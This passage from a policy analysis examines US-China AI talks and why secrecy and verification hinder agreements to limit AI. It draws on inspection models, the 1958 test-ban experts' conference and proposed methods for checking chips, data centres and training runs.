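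The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models through distillation is the closest parallel to 2014. American agencies made it on 8 September 2026, and the presidents still agreed on the dialogue sixteen days later, so the accusation alone did not stop them. China had likewise put up with years of American complaints about hacking before prosecutors charged five officers in 2014. Criminal charges against engineers at a Chinese AI company, or sanctions on the company, would be a harder test of the dialogue.

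Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted talks most often, causing the suspensions of both 2022 and 2024. An arms sale or a visit by a senior American politician could come at any time, and Bessent and He have no control over either.

Under the trade truce, the lower tariffs and China's pause on further rare earth controls both expire on 10 January 2027, a few days after the new Congress meets. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity, which could lead to more tariffs, is due to finish by the end of December. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, it could lose its regular meetings if the truce collapses. The deadline also gives Bessent and He a strong reason to keep talking until then. The pause on the mineral ban lasts until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), so China would still have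 something to withhold for seventeen days if the two governments missed the first date.

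## Secrecy and verification as barriers to negotiating limits

Even if the trade truce holds and no crisis breaks out over Taiwan, American and Chinese officials could discuss AI for years without negotiating a limit on it. Each government can choose what to reveal in a dialogue, but under a limit, each will want to check the other's compliance without relying on what the other chooses to disclose. Talks are attractive partly because each government learns about its rival, but inspections also let the rival learn about it, and in far more detail.

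### How inspection can rule out an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to stop an arms race that costs them both money. The usual answer, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Something must therefore stop governments from allowing such inspections.

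One explanation for why secrecy hinders agreements on limits is that inspectors learn more than whether a government is cheating. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how soldiers guard it and what else they keep there. An agreement therefore needs inspections that are likely enough to expose cheating that they deter it, but that don't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

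Suppose A inspects B, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the chance that A detects a secret weapons programme in a given period. In a simplified form that ignores the discounting of future gains, B will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, G is what B would gain from success, k is the programme's cost, and S is the reward for complying. B loses the reward if A detects the programme, or if the programme succeeds and the new weapons become obvious. This gives a minimum value of τ. A's temptation to exploit what it learns gives a maximum. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum.

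In an invented example, let λ = 0.2, G = 150, k = 6 and S = 40. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 150 − 6 = 24, and the left-hand side reaches 24 when τ is 50 percent. Suppose also that the deal is worth 50 to A. Turning against B would be worth 20 + 40τ to A if B keeps few other secrets near the inspected sites, and 20 + 100τ if it keeps many.

| Chance of detection (τ) | B's expected loss from cheating (must be at least 24) | A's gain from turning on B, few secrets (must be at most 50) | A's gain from turning on B, many secrets (must be at most 50) |
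|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.6 | 32 | 50 |
| 50% | 24 | 40 | 70 |
| 75% | 32 | 50 | 95 |
| 90% | 36.8 | 56 | 110 |

When there are few secrets nearby, any level of inspection from 50 to 75 percent supports a deal. When there are many, B cannot safely allow more than 30 percent, which is too little to deter it from cheating, so the two governments keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

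Some agreements need no inspection. If success were worth only 70 to B instead of 150, B would comply even with no chance of detection before the programme succeeded. Similarly, Biden and Xi may have been able to affirm in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, with no way to check compliance, because neither had much to gain by handing that decision to a machine. A government may also learn enough from its own satellites and spies that the other side doesn't have to admit inspectors.

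### The evidence from earlier arms races

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its construction. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because a country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and convert civilian aircraft factories to military production. Verifying limits on these forces would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

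Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The office responsible for hiding weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman also use satellites to explain why the American freeze proposal of 1964 failed but the later strategic arms talks succeeded. By the time of those talks, each superpower could count the other's missile silos from space. Satellites can't be the whole explanation, because Kosygin disagreed with Johnson about missile defence and wanted to settle Vietnam first.

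Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections, which used a sensor to detect banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones.

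The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though each race had causes besides the trade-off. The missile treaty shows that the danger from inspection is partly a matter of opinion. Soviet political leaders changed their minds about inspection after concluding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than protecting military strength.

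### What inspectors of AI would see

An agreement to limit AI could require checks on chips, data centres, training runs or finished models, and each check would expose something a rival wants to know.

| Subject of inspection | What the inspector needs to know | What else the inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many a country has, and where | Which military and intelligence sites use them |
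| Data centres | Their size, and whether any are hidden | Their security systems and weaknesses in their hardware |
| Training runs | How much computing power a developer used, and for what | Training methods, code and the model itself |
| Model tests | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | How capable an unreleased model is, and how to bring out that ability |

An inspector can photograph a missile without acquiring it, but inspecting an AI model could expose its weights to theft. The weights, the numbers that training produces, may be a developer's most valuable secret, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. Copying also makes models difficult to count, because a government could hand over one copy and keep another.

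A dangerous model has no distinctive physical signature. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear verification, where inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. Researchers are developing ways to examine a model's internals, but these methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

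Most proposals for verifying limits on AI count chips, because chips are physical objects and come from a few factories. But the same chips run climate simulations and ordinary commercial AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips are being used for, which brings them closer to the developers' secrets.

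### What is feasible now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, namely whistleblowers, staff who are interviewed, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these last three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that keeps its staff loyal or frightened. The technical methods could eventually protect secrets better, but until researchers solve several problems, a determined government could probably get around them.

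In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the engineer Ansari (2026) rated 20 verification mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Inspectors can already visit data centres and monitor electricity use. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator cooperated. Chips that securely count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use.

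Checking a chip's location is closer to practical. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using such checks to enforce American export controls, which would also test them for later agreements. That is a sensible way to find technical faults, but China would first encounter the method as part of a policy it strongly opposes.

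Other researchers are trying to reduce how much each side must trust the other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. The record would help show how the operator used the computers, but it would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology, given enough political will. This is probably true for detecting violations. But inspectors with more access also see more secrets, so a government may find inspections unacceptable even if they would work.

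Finding hidden data centres may be the hardest part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure a data centre's size by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match its computing power. A data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is usually recognisable in satellite images. At 1,000, the equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and a facility with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. The 10,000 threshold for detection comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a deliberately concealed site equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

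The lower the limit on training, the more a small hidden site matters. Four draft agreements would prohibit training above a ceiling, but the ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a site with 1,000 of them could reach the lowest ceiling in about a month but would need roughly 79 years to reach the highest. Satellites would probably miss a site that size. The highest ceiling is therefore much easier to police, but it permits far more powerful models. Better training methods will make choosing a ceiling harder, because developers will need fewer calculations to produce the same dangerous ability.

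### Technical work that rivals could share

Two governments that won't accept inspections might still study them together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined whether each of four kinds of joint work would make AI in general more capable, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

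| Area | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Revealing hardware details, or a partner hiding a flaw that lets it cheat later | Less difficult |
| Common protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | Governments using standards to favour their own companies | Less difficult |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software for safety research | A partner reusing it to build stronger AI | More difficult |
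| Methods for testing models | Revealing sensitive knowledge, or techniques that bring out dangerous abilities | More difficult |

These are qualitative judgements, and some of the researchers work for an organisation that runs dialogues with Chinese scientists, but their reasoning holds up well. People can write a protocol using knowledge both sides already have, and they can study how to check a claim about a model without seeing the model. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could explain these devices without revealing how its weapons worked.

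Testing, which Bessent has promised to discuss with China, is among the harder areas. The two governments could avoid much of the danger by comparing which abilities they test for without sharing the techniques that get the best performance from a model. They could also practise on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

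American and Soviet scientists did much of the technical work for an agreement before their diplomats began negotiating. In spring 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that they meet to establish whether a ban on nuclear tests could be monitored. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter but accepted. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets regarded the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

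The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed that instruments could readily detect tests in the air or the sea. Underground explosions were harder to identify because their signals resemble those of earthquakes, and the scientists had data from only one, an American test called Rainier. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of explosions down to one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify the same share of explosions of five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan.

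The next day, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the finding, particularly because the Soviet experts shared it. He proposed negotiations, which opened on 31 October.

The experts had not settled who would investigate the events that their instruments couldn't identify, perhaps 20 to 100 a year. The Western side wanted inspectors to visit the site of every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted each case decided by a commission whose members would each have a veto. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites the experts' estimate that a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles. That is a large area for a secretive government to open to foreigners.

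In January 1959 American negotiators presented data from new underground tests. Their seismologists thought the data showed that small explosions were much harder to identify than the experts had believed. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how scientists from both countries split along national lines when they discussed this in November. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. The Americans also presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet scientists rejected it. The American physicist Hans Bethe defended the theory even though he supported a test ban, so politics alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

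Time reported in the early 1960s that the Soviets called inspections a form of espionage, while the US secretary of state called the Soviet attitude "an obsession". By early 1963 Moscow was offering two or three inspections a year on its territory and Washington wanted seven. That summer the two governments agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Within a few years, seismologists could monitor underground explosions as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but countries went on to conduct more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades.

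The experts satisfied Eisenhower's condition for negotiating, and talks opened ten weeks after they finished. But the experts could not decide how many undetected explosions the United States could tolerate, or how many foreign inspectors the Soviet Union would admit. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, also defended the experts' report as binding when new data arrived.

A joint American and Chinese report on detecting hidden data centres would face the same difficulty, probably sooner, because AI changes faster than seismology did. The report would be more useful if the scientists agreed in advance how new evidence would change their conclusions.

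### Which agreements need the least inspection

The possible agreements below run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Agreement | Inspection needed | Main secrets at risk | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of incidents | None | Whatever the caller decides to reveal | Yes |
| A common definition of an incident | None | Very few | Yes |
| Joint research on verification | Access to a shared test site | Some details of hardware | Yes |
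| Declaring large data centres | Satellites and occasional visits | The location of military computing | Mostly, for the largest sites |
| Keeping a register of advanced chips | Location checks and sales records | Which government agencies have them | Soon |
| Requiring the same safety test before release | Access to the model or to proof of its results | The abilities of unreleased models | Only with considerable access |
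| Limiting training | Constant monitoring of known data centres and a search for hidden ones | Methods, code and models | Only with very intrusive inspections |

A government could break the first agreement by keeping quiet about an incident. But the other government would often notice the damage, and secrecy would bring little benefit, so the agreement can work without inspectors.

Going from declaring data centres to limiting training is a much larger step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, would have the United States and China each run their own checks. That would reassure a government that doesn't trust an international agency, but it would also give each country information about its rival's AI industry. A neutral inspectorate could instead report only whether a country was complying,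 but both governments would have to trust it. The CIA's infiltration of the weapons inspections in Iraq makes that harder.

Limits on research would be even more intrusive, because inspectors would need to know what scientists were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check compliance with such limits and acknowledges that its findings could also help people evade them.

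### Whether verification is only an excuse

Critics with opposite aims doubt that inspection is the real obstacle. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect an agreement, in which case better detection would achieve little. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Conclusion* instead criticises opponents of a test ban, who often had an interest in testing, for repeatedly objecting that nobody could be absolutely certain there was no cheating.

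There is some historical evidence for both views. A gap of four or five inspections a year was small compared with what a comprehensive test ban might have achieved, and Soviet leaders accepted inspections in 1987 once they wanted a treaty. But governments limited battleships and missile silos when they could count them, and repeatedly failed to limit forces they could not count. Agreements would not have followed the ability to monitor so closely if verification had been only an excuse.

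The critics are mostly right about the United States and China as of December 2026. Neither has proposed a limit on AI to the other, so a disagreement over inspection can't yet be what is stopping them. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides would be better off if they stopped racing. A government that expects to win may not believe that, and no inspection system would change that belief.

Verification still matters at this stage because it takes a long time to prepare. By Ansari's figures, secure counting on chips could take eight years to become widespread. If the two governments wait until they want a limit, their only option may be intrusive inspections, which they are most likely to refuse. Governments that are serious about a future limit can pay for the research now and state the minimum chance of catching a violation that they would accept. If one of them then raises that minimum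 each time the methods improve, the other will have good reason to think it is using verification as an excuse to avoid a limit.
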